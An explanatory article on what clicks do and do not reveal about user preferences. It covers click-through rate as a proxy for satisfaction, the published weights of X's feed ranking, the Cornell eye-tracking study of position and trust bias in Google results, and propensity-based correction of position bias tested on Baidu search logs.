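# What clicks reveal about users' preferences, and what they do not

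## What a click records and how a system learns from it

Search engines, news sites, video platforms and social feeds hold far more items than anyone could look through, so software picks a handful for each visitor and ranks them. Much of that software learns from clicks. When someone opens a link, a story or a video, the service records the click, and the ranking software uses it as evidence of what that person, and others who behave like them, will want to see next. The evidence is real, but it establishes only that someone opened the item. It takes a further inference to conclude that they were glad they opened it, want more like it or share its politics, and that inference can go wrong at several points.

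Researchers who study recommender systems (software that chooses items for a particular user) distinguish between explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is what users deliberately tell a system through ratings, survey answers or a "not interested" button. Implicit feedback is what the system infers from behaviour such as clicks, viewing time and purchases. Jannach, Lerche and Zanker describe a continuum between the two in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*. For example, a listener who rates a track gives an explicit opinion of the track and an implicit hint about the artist. Clicks are well towards the implicit end. Engagement is a broader term for any recorded interaction with an item, including clicks, time spent, likes, replies and shares.

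### The click log

A click log has one row for each impression, meaning one showing of an item to a user, whether or not the user noticed it. A few invented rows from a news site might look like this:

| Time | User | Position on page | Item | Clicked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 08:14:02 | 5521 | 1 | Storm closes coast road | 0 |
| 08:14:02 | 5521 | 2 | Minister resigns | 1 |
| 08:14:02 | 5521 | 3 | Lentil soup in ten minutes | 0 |

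User 5521 loaded the page, got three stories and opened the middle one. We don't know why she passed over the other two. She may have learned all she needed from the storm headline. She may never have scrolled as far as the soup, which would be a case of position bias, the tendency of items to gain or lose clicks because of where they are on the page. The hundreds of stories that the site did not show her have no rows. This gap is exposure bias, which arises because users can click only on what the system shows them.

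Most ranking systems learn from such a table by prediction. For each row, the model takes the information the site had before the click (who the user is, what the item is, the time of day) and estimates the probability of a click, *p*. The last column is the training label, 1 for a click and 0 for none. A common measure of the model's error is −ln *p* when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is 0. If *p* is 0.08, the error is about 2.53 when the user clicks and 0.08 when the user does not. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average error. For a group of impressions that the model cannot distinguish, the average is lowest when *p* equals the share that ended in a click, so if 80 out of 1,000 did, the best *p* is 0.08. This share is called the click-through rate, or CTR.

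Other systems use the click as a reward, the number a learning system is trained to maximize. The system shows an item, receives 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not, and shifts its later choices towards whatever has produced the most reward. Its average reward per impression is again the click-through rate. So a model that sorts items by predicted clicks and a system that uses clicks as reward have the same objective, and they share a weakness in how they handle the zeros. Jannach and colleagues point out that implicit signals are often positive-only, because people leave evidence of what they chose but hardly any of what they disliked. Recording every missing click as 0 fills this gap with a guess, which treats a reader who hated the soup recipe the same as one who never saw it.

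### From exposure to agreement

The log records that the service showed an item and that the person opened it. Concluding that the person prefers the item means inferring that they noticed it and found it attractive before opening it, and that they then found it worthwhile, wanted more like it and, if the item is political, agreed with it.

Before clicking on an item, a person sees only what is visible from outside, such as a headline, a thumbnail, or the name of a source. A click is therefore decent evidence of interest, which is wanting to open the item, but much weaker evidence of satisfaction, which is judging afterwards that it was worth opening. Time spent on the page helps less than one might hope. Jannach and colleagues note that a long visit can mean that the reader is absorbed, that the text is hard to follow, or that something else has distracted her.

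A satisfied user doesn't always want more of the same, either. Someone who has just read a good explanation of how to bleed a radiator doesn't need another. Even a purchase can be misleading. Jannach and colleagues mention the shopper who is disappointed later and the one who was buying for a friend.

Whether a person clicks on a political item does not establish their political preferences, meaning the parties, policies or positions they support, because people open such items for many reasons besides agreement. A voter may read an opponent's speech in order to argue with it, or skip her own party's manifesto because she knows what it contains. Finding out what she supports would require an outside source, such as a survey or a voting record.

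Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person does, from stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. Clicks reveal preferences, but only weakly. A choice reveals most when the person knew the options and gave something up to choose, whereas a click takes a second, the user can undo it at once, and the options were whatever the service happened to show. Stated preferences have faults too. Jannach and colleagues observe that many people use film ratings to judge a film's quality more than to record how much they enjoyed it, and suggest that recommendations based on behaviour might therefore be more reliable. Both kinds of evidence may also be accurate and still conflict, because people click on impulse on things they would turn down on reflection.

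### Two stories

Suppose a news site shows story A to 1,000 readers and story B to another 1,000, choosing the readers at random and using the same slot on the page. Suppose it also learns afterwards, from everyone who clicked, whether the story was worth reading.

| | Story A | Story B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 80 | 50 |
| Satisfied readers | 24 | 40 |
| Satisfied share of those who clicked | 30% | 80% |

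With clicks as the reward, A averages 0.08 per impression and B averages 0.05, so the system comes to favour A. With satisfied readers as the reward, A averages 0.024 and B averages 0.040, so the system favours B. The data are sound in both cases. The click-through rate is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure, and here it ranks the two stories in the opposite order from reader satisfaction.

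When do they agree? Write *c* for a story's click-through rate and *s* for the share of its clickers who end up satisfied. Satisfied readers per impression then come to *c* × *s*. If A has the higher click-through rate, A also wins on satisfaction exactly when

*c*(A) / *c*(B) > *s*(B) / *s*(A).

In words, the ratio of A's clicks to B's must be greater than the ratio of B's satisfaction rate to A's. Here the click ratio is 80/50, or 1.6, and the satisfaction ratio is 80/30, or about 2.7, so the two rankings disagree. For them to agree, more than 40 of story A's 80 readers would have had to be satisfied. For a whole catalogue without ties, the rankings agree when the inequality holds for every pair, with A as the item with more clicks. That is guaranteed if all items satisfy the same share of their readers, or if the items with more clicks satisfy at least as large a share as those with fewer.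 The inequality fails most easily between items with similar click-through rates, where a modest difference in quality can reverse the order. It can also fail when a publisher raises *c* in ways that lower *s*, such as writing a headline that promises more than the story delivers.

Ranking by *s* alone would not solve the problem, because a story with five clicks and five satisfied readers would score 100 percent and beat B, despite pleasing only five people in a thousand. Counting only satisfied readers ignores the 56 people whom story A disappointed and the 10 whom B did. If each of them counts as minus one, A scores −32 and B scores +30. How much a disappointing visit should count against a good one is a value judgement that cannot be derived from click data.

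### Why services use clicks all the same

A service could instead ask people what they like, but few answer. Ratings take effort, and users may see no immediate benefit in giving them. Jannach and colleagues report that some popular items on Amazon collect many ratings while most of the catalogue has none. Clicks come from everyone who uses the service, as a by-product of using it.

Clicks accumulate much faster than survey answers. In the example above, 1,000 impressions per story are enough to separate a rate of 8 percent from one of 5 percent with fair confidence (the gap is about 2.7 standard errors). If one reader in a hundred answered a survey, Story A's 80 readers would produce about one answer. Collecting 80 answers would take about 100,000 impressions, and by then a news story may be stale. No questionnaire could cover everything a large platform ranks, either. In an older account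 of its News Feed, Facebook said it had to rank more than a thousand posts per user per day for over two billion people.

Clicks also carry information that a service should use. The readers in the example found A's headline more interesting than B's, and interest matters when people choose what to read. A feed that ignored it would fill up with worthy items that nobody opens. But collecting more clicks doesn't show whether readers were satisfied. A million more impressions would pin down A's click-through rate of 8 percent very precisely, but would not reveal that only 30 percent of the readers who clicked were satisfied. Random misclicks average out over a large log, but a consistent gap between interest and satisfaction remains.

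### Many actions, one score: the ranking code of X

Large feeds no longer rank posts by clicks alone. They predict many actions and add up the predictions. The social network X, formerly Twitter, announced the release of the code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), so outsiders can see how it does this. The system gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, and passes them to a model called Phoenix. Phoenix works from the last 128 posts the user engaged with, as Social Media Today reported.

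In the README, the file that introduces the code, X lists fifteen actions whose probability the model predicts for each post. The user may like the post, reply to it, repost it, quote it, click on it, click through to the author's profile, watch its video, expand its photo, share it, linger over it or follow its author. She may also mark it "not interested", block the author, mute the author or report the post. The score is then

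score = Σ weight(*i*) × P(action *i*),

with positive weights for actions such as liking and sharing and negative ones for blocking, muting and reporting. X (2026) kept the same fifteen actions and the same formula in its update of 15 May.

The README gave the signs of the weights but not their sizes. X added the working values on 13 August, and Antipov (2026) reported them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for the Russian news site SecurityLab. A click on the post has a weight of 0.4, a like 0.5, a repost 1, and a reply or a quotation 5. Copying the post's link, which usually means sending it to somebody outside X, has a weight of 20. The negative weights are −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

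Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take the action, not the number of people who have already taken it, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Social Media Today presented the weights in roughly that way, as points per action, and X's developers added a note the day after the release to correct that reading. On average, the probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a very large weight to affect the score at all. Without such a weight, an action with a predicted probability near zero plays almost no part in the ranking, as Facebook's older account describes.

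To show how the sum behaves, this example applies X's weights to invented probabilities for two posts. One is a teaser that many people would open, and the other is a provocation that fewer people would open but more would reply to.

| Predicted action | Weight | Teaser: probability | Teaser: contribution | Provocation: probability | Provocation: contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
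| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.00004 | −0.009 |
| Score | | | 0.080 | | 0.125 |

The provocative post ranks higher with less than half as many expected clicks as the other post, and being four times as likely to be reported barely lowers its score. About one viewer in 4,300 would have to report it before the two posts scored the same. This kind of feed is therefore less likely to promote empty teasers than one that ranks by clicks, but more likely to promote other posts that make people reply.

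Other rules then adjust the scores. According to Antipov, X multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, lowers the scores of posts by an author who keeps reappearing, and raises the scores of some posts by little-known authors. The adjusted scores determine which posts get impressions, and therefore which rows the next round of training will have. Companies change the weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed of the formula that Twitter published in 2023. The August values are therefore a snapshot, and publishing them does not prove that X's servers use the same ones.

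The sum mixes implicit signals, such as clicks and lingering, with explicit ones, such as "not interested". It has no term for the probability that the user will be satisfied. People at X have to decide how much each action counts as a sign of value, and the actions are as ambiguous as clicks. Facebook said it surveyed users on whether a post had been worth their time and used the answers to judge which predicted actions should count for more.

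Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote on 18 August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" in people's feeds, because when people replied in anger, the system showed them more of what had angered them. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) includes his post. In July, X tried to fix this by multiplying the reply prediction by 15 when the post comes from a friend. Bier claimed that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's reporter saw no such drop in their own feed. The change uses friendship as a proxy for the tone of a reply, so an angry reply to a friend now counts for more than a grateful reply to a stranger.

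## Google searchers under an eye tracker

A click log does not record where a person looked. This matters in search because a search engine puts the result it has scored highest at the top. If that result gets the most clicks, it may be the best one, it may be the only one people looked at, or people may have assumed that whatever Google puts first must be good. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tried to distinguish these explanations by tracking students' eyes as they used Google and secretly changing the order of the results for some of them.

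### The experiment

The students, all Cornell undergraduates, used Google to answer ten questions. For five they had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and for the other five a fact, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. They chose their own queries and gave their answers aloud. They knew the study was about searching the web, but not that the researchers were interested in the results page.

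A camera recorded each student's fixations, the pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds when the eye rests on one spot. Readers take in most of what they read during these pauses. The researchers used the fixations to work out which snippets each student had viewed. A snippet here is everything Google shows about a result before the click, including the page's title, a short extract and the address.

In the first phase, 34 students saw Google's results in their normal order, and the eye tracker produced usable data for 29 of them. Another 22 students took part in the second phase, in which a server between them and Google controlled the order of the results. Of the 16 with usable eye data, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page of results in reverse order. When the researchers asked afterwards, nobody had suspected anything.

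The researchers compared the clicks with the judgments of five other people, who ranked the results by how promising their snippets looked. These judges saw the first-phase snippets in random order, so Google's ranking could not sway them. When two judges both had a preference between two snippets, they agreed 89.5% of the time. No method of inferring preferences from clicks can realistically be expected to do better, since even people who are asked directly disagree on roughly one pair in ten. For the second phase, the judges ranked the snippets and, separately, the pages behind them.

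### The first two results

The students mostly read from the top down. They reached the first two results almost at once and viewed them about equally often, but they clicked the first far more. Views dropped from the third result onwards, and again after about the sixth, where the students had to scroll.

Unequal attention could therefore explain why the eighth result gets few clicks, but it doesn't obviously explain why the second gets so many fewer than the first. Google's first result may have been better. The researchers checked this by comparing the second-phase clicks with the judges' rankings. The table covers the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results. The last column pools the two conditions.

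| Judges' view of the snippets | Normal order: clicks on first / second | Top two swapped: clicks on first / second | Share going to the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First is better | 19 / 1 | 15 / 1 | 94% |
| Equally good | 9 / 1 | 11 / 3 | 83% |
| Second is better | 5 / 2 | 10 / 7 | 63% |

If the students had gone by the snippets alone, they would have chosen the better result equally often in either position. In the normal order, they chose it 19 times out of 20 when it was first and 2 times out of 7 when it was second. With the top two results swapped, the figures were 15 out of 16 and 7 out of 17. Joachims, Granka and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007) and calculated that chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand, in each condition. The middle row may be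 the plainest evidence. When the judges rated the two snippets equally good, the students chose the first one 20 times and the second 4 times.

Relevance clearly mattered too, since the first result's share fell from 94% to 63% when the second was more relevant. When the results appeared in reverse order, students looked further down the page. The average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

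### Position bias, trust bias and quality bias

Position bias is the broadest of the three terms and covers every reason an item's place on the page affects its clicks. One reason is that people don't see items far down the page. Another is trust bias, where people see two results and click on the higher one because they assume Google had good reason to rank it higher.

The difference matters for anyone trying to correct the data. Many models of search clicks rest on an assumption that *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026), a study of how people look at rows of recommendations, traces to eye-tracking research:

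P(click) = P(examined) × P(attractive, once examined).

Trust bias means that position affects both whether people examine a result and whether they click on it once they have. A search engine could correct for the first effect by estimating how often people examine each position and adjusting the click counts, an approach researchers later tested on Baidu's logs. That correction alone would leave the top result with some of the advantage it gets from its position.

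I think the experiment is strong evidence that position matters and weaker evidence that trust is the reason. Before clicking on the first result, students had looked at the second in only 56.8% of cases. (The near-equal viewing figures cover all results pages, including those where the student clicked on nothing.) The tracker missed some glances, since in 9.4% of these cases it recorded no look even at the clicked result. Still, many students seem to have taken the first link that looked good enough without comparing it with the next, and they could do that without trusting Google at all. The 2007 article is more careful about this than the original paper, presenting the effect of position as a finding and trust as a conjecture about the cause.

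Quality bias is the effect that the quality of the surrounding results has on whether a link gets clicked. A mediocre link may get a click among bad links that it would not get among good ones. The researchers measured this with the judges' rankings, in which 1 is the most relevant. Counting only clicks on the top five positions, the average relevance rank of a clicked result was 2.67 in the normal and swapped conditions and 3.27 in the reversed one, so students who got a worse ranking clicked on less relevant links. A 2007 recalculation compared only the reversed and normal conditions and found a smaller gap, with averages of 2.45 for reversed and 2.10 for normal.

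However, position bias alone could have produced the drop, because the reversed page only changed the order of the results. People who favour the top of the page will click on worse links if the worse links are there. A cleaner test would keep one result in place and change only its neighbours. Quality bias is still very plausible, and if it is real, click-through rates from different pages are not comparable. A result clicked 8% of the time among poor alternatives may be worse than one clicked 5% of the time among excellent ones.

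### Reading clicks as comparisons

As a remedy, Joachims and colleagues proposed treating a click as a sign that the result looked better than the ones the person had passed over, rather than as a judgment that the result was good. In 2007 they linked this to the economic theory of revealed preference.

Suppose someone gets a list of seven results and clicks on numbers 1, 3 and 5. If she reads from the top down, she passed over result 2 on her way to result 3, and passed over 2 and 4 on her way to 5. Writing ">" for "is more relevant than", her clicks give

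3 > 2, 5 > 2 and 5 > 4.

The searcher's clicks on results 1, 3 and 5 don't show how those three rank against each other, or how they compare with results 6 and 7, which she may never have seen. The click on result 1 yields no comparison at all, because there was nothing above it to skip. A click on the top result might only reflect trust in Google's ranking, so the method guards against this trust bias by counting only clicks that go against Google's order. It also compares results only with others on the same results page, so it doesn't depend on whether a click on a poor results page is as strong a sign of preference as a click on a good one.

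The general rule, called "Click > Skip Above", infers that a searcher preferred a clicked result to every unclicked result above it. In the first phase, 80.8% of these inferred preferences matched the judges', counting only pairs on which a judge had a preference. Guessing would have scored 50%, and the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. In the second phase, the rule scored 88.0% in the normal order, 79.6% with the top two results swapped and 83.0% with the page reversed, differences that could have been due to chance. The best argument for the rule is that reordering the page changed people's clicks a good deal but changed the rule's accuracy rather little. However, the samples were small (the 88.0% has a margin of 9.5 points either way), so a real drop of several points could have gone unnoticed.

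The researchers tried four other rules on the same clicks. The table shows each rule applied to the example, assuming the person clicked on 1, 3 and 5 in that order, and the rule's agreement with the judges.

| Rule | Preferences in the example | First phase, snippets | Reversed page, snippets | Second phase, whole pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked beats all skipped above | 3 > 2, 5 > 2, 5 > 4 | 80.8% | 83.0% | 78.2% |
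| Last click beats all skipped above | 5 > 2, 5 > 4 | 83.1% | 84.6% | 80.9% |
| Clicked beats skipped directly above | 3 > 2, 5 > 4 | 82.3% | 79.5% | 80.7% |
| Clicked beats unclicked directly below | 1 > 2, 3 > 4, 5 > 6 | 84.1% | 70.0% | 67.4% |
| Later click beats earlier click | 3 > 1, 5 > 1, 5 > 3 | 67.2% | 28.6% | 64.3% |

The rule that scored highest in the first phase, at 84.1%, assumes that users prefer a clicked result to the one below it. This rule is nearly useless for improving a search engine because it can only confirm the existing order. Google's order is usually right, so the rule looks accurate even when the clicks mean nothing. It would score 62.4% on the clicks of a person who always chose the first link without reading.

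"Click > Skip Above" has the opposite weakness. Every preference it produces ranks a lower result above a higher one, so a system trained only on these preferences could satisfy all of them by reversing the list. It needs some other constraint or training signal to keep good results in place.

The rule also relies on people having seen the results they skipped, which is only roughly true. The tracker registered a look at the second result before 82.6% of clicks on the third, but before only 63.6% of clicks on the fifth. The researchers found no consistent gain from comparing a clicked result only with the one directly above it.

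### From the snippet to the page

A judge looking at a snippet has the same information as someone about to click, so agreement with the snippet judges shows that clicks track interest, but not whether the page turns out to be useful. For the second phase as a whole, "Click > Skip Above" agreed with the judges on 83.1% of pairs when they judged snippets and 78.2% when they judged pages. Agreement also fell for three of the other four rules described above. The four drops averaged about three points, and none of the individual differences was statistically significant.

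In this phase, the judges agreed with each other on 82.5% of snippet pairs and 86.4% of page pairs. Clicks matched the judges on snippets about as often as the judges matched each other, but fell eight points short of that level on pages. This is what one would expect if a click mostly measures interest.

I expect the gap to be wider in many other settings. Google takes its extracts from the pages themselves and picks them to fit the query, while a headline writer has more freedom to overpromise. Relevance to a factual question is also narrower than satisfaction, and the judges assessed it rather than the students who had clicked.

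The rule that a later-clicked result is better than an earlier-clicked one was more accurate when students' clicks were compared with judgments of pages (64.3%) than with judgments of snippets (46.9%). The researchers suggest that a student may click on a link because of a misleading snippet, find the page disappointing, and return to try another. The difference could be due to chance, but if this explanation is right, returning to the results page is evidence about the quality of the page the student just left.

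Students often clicked on nothing, as with about 40% of queries in the second phase. In 2007, Joachims and colleagues used such searches to infer preferences. For example, if someone typed "oed", clicked on nothing, then typed "oxford english dictionary" and clicked on a result, the researchers counted that result as better than the top two results of the first search. These preferences matched the page judgements 84.5% of the time, close to the 86.4% ceiling, so rejecting a whole page and trying again seems to be stronger evidence than most clicks. However, the researchers knew which queries belonged together because they had set the questions. A working search engine has to infer this from the queries, and it also has to allow for people who click on nothing because the results page has already answered their question.

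### Later eye-tracking studies

These findings come from a few dozen people. Each manipulated condition had usable eye data from five students, and the statistical tests treat every preference as independent, even when several come from the same search. The researchers acknowledged that the participants were young, well educated and used to searching. The participants also saw a plain list of about ten links, because the server had removed the adverts.

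*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) comes closest to a replication. It repeated a sister study by the same Cornell group, using the same three orderings with 25 German students. Google's top result took about 80% of first clicks in its usual place. In second place it took about 55%, still more than the result above it, and at the bottom of a reversed page it took about 50%. Position affected what people looked at more than relevance did, though relevance had the larger effect on what they clicked.

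This tentatively suggests that people may rely less on Google's order than the Cornell students did. Most of the German participants were studying library and information management or a related subject, and may have had lessons in searching. They also rated the relevance of the results themselves after each task. The researchers see this as an advantage, but people may rate a result more highly because they have just clicked on it.

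The results page has changed since then. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, showed 36 people copies of Google pages with an AI Overview, a machine-written summary, above the usual links. Participants spent an average of 27.3 seconds per page looking at the summary and 14.8 seconds on all ten links together. They still read the links from the top down, and clicks still fell with rank. But the first link took 9% of viewing time, compared with 31% in an earlier study of pages with only links, though the studies also differed in other ways. The researchers had removed the source links from the summaries, so participants could not click on the part of the page they looked at most. The researchers also didn't shuffle the links, so the effect of position on clicks can't be separated from the effect of relevance.

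The Cornell, German and Australian experiments all used computer screens. A phone shows fewer results at once, so the drop that the Cornell students showed after the sixth result would presumably come earlier. Other layouts undermine the comparisons more seriously. *RecGaze* (2025), which introduces an eye-tracking dataset for carousels (the rows of items that scroll sideways on streaming services), describes good evidence that people read single lists from the top down, both in search and in recommender systems. In grids of images, however, people favour the middle and skip whole rows. An unclicked item above the clicked one can't then be assumed to have been rejected, because the viewer may never have looked at it.

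Even an ordinary results page may offer little to compare. In *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results* (2025), which covers 2,776 results pages, participants finished 97.4% of their tasks with a single click, as the researchers had expected. "Click > Skip Above" yields no preferences when that click is on the top result, because there are no results above it to skip. And wherever the click falls, there is no click order to analyze.

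### Learning from the order of clicks today

*IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) draws much bolder conclusions from click order than the Cornell data would support. It describes a system that recommends products with uncertain outcomes, such as shares. The system assumes that a person clicks on products in order of attractiveness, most attractive first, and prefers the last product clicked to every product left unclicked. For clicks on 1, 3 and 5 in a list of seven, this gives 1 > 3, 3 > 5, and 5 ahead of 2, 4, 6 and 7. The Cornell rule gives three preferences from the same clicks, while this system gives six, including two about products below the last click, which the person may not have seen.

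In the first phase at Cornell, the judges preferred the later of two clicked snippets 67.2% of the time, so assuming that the snippet clicked first was the better one would have been right in only about a third of cases. On the reversed pages, it would have been right in about 71%. The margins of error are wide, but whether the earlier or later click marks the better snippet seems to depend on how the page is arranged. Choosing among eight shares differs from looking up a fact, and perhaps investors do click on their favourites first. Wei and Liu tested the system only on a simulated user, whose clicks came from a formula for its taste in risk, with random errors added. The system recovered that taste better than four other methods did. But the errors did not depend on position, so the test does not show how well the system would work with real people who favour whatever is at the top of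 the screen.

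## Correcting for position: the test on Baidu's search logs

"Click > Skip Above" discards much of a click log, including every click on the top result. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) proposed keeping every click and giving more weight to clicks on results that people look at less often. If people look at the fifth result a fifth as often as the first, a click on the fifth counts five times as much. Researchers call this approach unbiased learning to rank. It did well in simulations and on one small search engine, but it hardly improved the rankings when researchers tried it on logs from Baidu, China's largest search engine.

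### Dividing by the propensity

The method rests on the examination model, the formula for search clicks given in the previous section. The chance that a person looks at an item is the propensity, *e*(*k*), and depends only on the position *k*. The chance that she then finds the item attractive, *a*, depends only on the item and on what she searched for. So

P(click at position *k*) = *e*(*k*) × *a*.

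Now count each click as 1/*e*(*k*) instead of 1, and leave each missing click at 0. An impression at position *k* contributes 1/*e*(*k*) with probability *e*(*k*) × *a*, and nothing otherwise. Its expected contribution is therefore

*e*(*k*) × *a* × 1/*e*(*k*) = *a*.

The propensity cancels at every position, so the average over all of an item's impressions equals its attractiveness in expectation, even if the item has moved around the page. The proof requires that the model is right, that the service knows the propensities, and that none of them is zero. (Items that the service never shows have no clicks to reweight.)

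Suppose two results each get 100 impressions, one at rank 1 and the other at rank 5.

| | Result at rank 1 | Result at rank 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impressions | 100 | 100 |
| Clicks | 30 | 10 |
| Propensity | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Corrected clicks | 30 | 50 |

Only about 20 of the 100 people looked at the result at rank 5, and half of them clicked on it. If all 100 had looked, about 50 would have clicked. The result at rank 5 got fewer clicks than the first result, but its count is higher after both are corrected for position.

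The correction also removes the need to guess what a missing click means, because the extra weight on the clicks makes up, on average, for the people who would have clicked if they had looked. Joachims and colleagues used the correction to score whole rankings, including ones nobody had seen yet. For each clicked result, they divide its position in the new ranking by the propensity of the position where the person clicked, then add up these values. A lower total is better, and results without clicks add nothing. They also showed that mistaken clicks do not change which ranking comes out best, provided that people click more readily on relevant results than on irrelevant ones and make mistakes at the same rate in every position.

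### The price in variance

Corrected counts are right on average, but a single count can be far off. In the example, the clicks at rank 1 have a standard deviation of about 4.6 from chance alone. At rank 5 the standard deviation is only 3 clicks, but each click counts five times, so the corrected count has a standard deviation of 15. The second result's lead of 50 to 30 is then about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be luck. It would take 900 impressions at rank 5 to measure that result as precisely as 100 impressions at rank 1 would, and about 20,000 at a position with a propensity of 0.01.

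A common remedy is clipping, which replaces any divisor below a chosen floor with the floor itself. With a floor of 0.4, the 10 clicks count as 25 and the standard deviation halves to 7.5. But 25 is half the correct figure, so the result at rank 5 falls behind again.

Simulations by Joachims and colleagues show when correcting for position is worthwhile. They took search results labelled by human judges and generated artificial clicks, making the chance that a user looked at a result proportional to 1 divided by its rank. With few clicks, a model that ignored position did better than the corrected one, though clipping helped the corrected model. As the clicks accumulated, the corrected model approached the quality of one trained on the human labels, while the uncorrected model hardly improved.

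### Estimating the propensities

Without eye trackers, the service has to estimate the propensities from clicks. The cleanest method is to move results at random. If the same result sometimes appears at rank 1 and sometimes at rank *k*, its attractiveness cancels:

CTR at *k* / CTR at 1 = *e*(*k*) / *e*(1).

If a result has a click-through rate of 30% in first place and 6% in fifth, the ratio is 0.2. Ratios are enough for the method, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change the order of the results.

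Joachims and colleagues ran such swaps for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, exchanging the top result with one from a random position in the first 21. They trained two rankers on three weeks of ordinary clicks, one with the correction and one without, and compared them on live searches by interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list and counts the clicks on each ranking's results. The corrected ranker got more clicks on 95 queries, fewer on 60 and the same number on 102. It also beat the engine's existing hand-tuned ranker, by 87 to 48 with 83 ties. The gain was sizeable, but because the test measured only clicks, it shows that users found the corrected ranker's results more attractive, not whether they were happier with them.

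Random swaps give some people worse results, so services often look for changes of position that have already happened, for instance in an A/B test of two rankers. This requires no new swaps, but it is riskier because a search engine usually moves a result for a reason. If it puts a page about flooding at the top whenever it rains, the page gets more clicks there partly because more people want it that day. The estimate would count those extra clicks as an effect of position.

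If a result never changes position, we cannot use the log to separate propensity from attractiveness. Ten clicks in 100 impressions at rank 5 could mean a propensity of 0.2 and an attractiveness of 0.5, or 0.5 and 0.2, or 1.0 and 0.1. All three predict the same clicks, so more impressions at that rank would not help us choose between them. Statisticians call such a model unidentified.

In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) worked out when two-tower models, which are popular in industry, can avoid this problem. In these models, one neural network estimates relevance from a result's content, and another estimates the effect of position. During training, the model adds the two outputs to predict clicks. The service then ranks results using only the relevance network. A graph can show whether the data suffice. Each position is a dot, and a line joins two dots if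 the same result has appeared in both positions for the same query. If the lines connect all the dots, directly or through other dots, the data determine how the positions compare.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke proved that two very similar results shown in different positions can substitute for an exact swap, where the same result appears in both, as long as the model gives similar results similar scores. However, the more features a model uses to describe each result, the fewer such similar pairs there will be.

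In practice, it is hard to know how far to trust an estimate. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, point out that existing methods usually give a single value for each propensity and each item's attractiveness, even when many other combinations fit the clicks equally well. Their model gives a distribution of plausible values instead. They concede that, in theory, its training objective is best satisfied when each distribution shrinks to a single point, so the spread is a rough guide to the uncertainty rather than a calibrated measure.

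### When position also changes the decision to click

If people also click more readily on high results out of trust, as the Cornell researchers conjectured, the cancellation fails.

Suppose people click on every relevant result they look at. At rank 1, they also click on 20% of the irrelevant results they look at, out of trust, but at rank 5 they click on none. The propensities are still 1.0 and 0.2. A result that half of searchers would consider relevant then gets a click-through rate of 60% at rank 1 and 10% at rank 5. Dividing by the propensities gives 0.60 and 0.50 for the same result. No other pair of divisors would give every result the same score at both ranks, because a result that no searcher would consider relevant gets a click-through rate of 20% at rank 1 and 0% at rank 5.

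The solution is to let the chance of a click after a look depend on position too. Write *h*(*k*) for that chance when the result is relevant, *f*(*k*) for when it is irrelevant, and *r* for the share of searchers who would consider the result relevant. Then

P(click at *k*) = *e*(*k*) × [*h*(*k*) × *r* + *f*(*k*) × (1 − *r*)] = α(*k*) × *r* + β(*k*),

where α(*k*) = *e*(*k*) × (*h*(*k*) − *f*(*k*)) and β(*k*) = *e*(*k*) × *f*(*k*). Mathematicians call a multiple plus a constant an affine function, and Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proposed affine corrections for this reason. Instead of only dividing, the service subtracts β(*k*) and then divides by α(*k*). At rank 1 in the example, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, so the corrected value is (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.50. At rank 5, α is 0.2 and β is zero, which gives 0.50 again. The cost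 is that the service has to estimate two numbers for each position instead of one.

### The Baidu data

For years, researchers tested these corrections mostly on simulated clicks. Such tests favour the corrections, because whoever simulates the clicks decides how users behave, and often chooses the behaviour that the correction assumes. In 2022, Zou, Mao and colleagues, most of them from Baidu, released real data on a much larger scale. Their paper, *A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, describes 1.2 billion search sessions from April of that year, with the clicks and the position of each result. For another 7,008 queries, experts rated nearly 400,000 query-document pairs from 0 (useless or outdated) to 4 (relevant, timely and authoritative).

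Researchers can use the dataset, known as Baidu-ULTR, to train a model on clicks and check its rankings against the experts' labels. The usual score is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, which adds up the label values of the top ten results, giving less weight to results further down. A result in second place counts for 63% of what it would count for in first place, and one in tenth place for 29%. Zou and colleagues found that a model trained on raw clicks scored 6.17, while four methods of correcting for position scored between 6.18 and 6.24.

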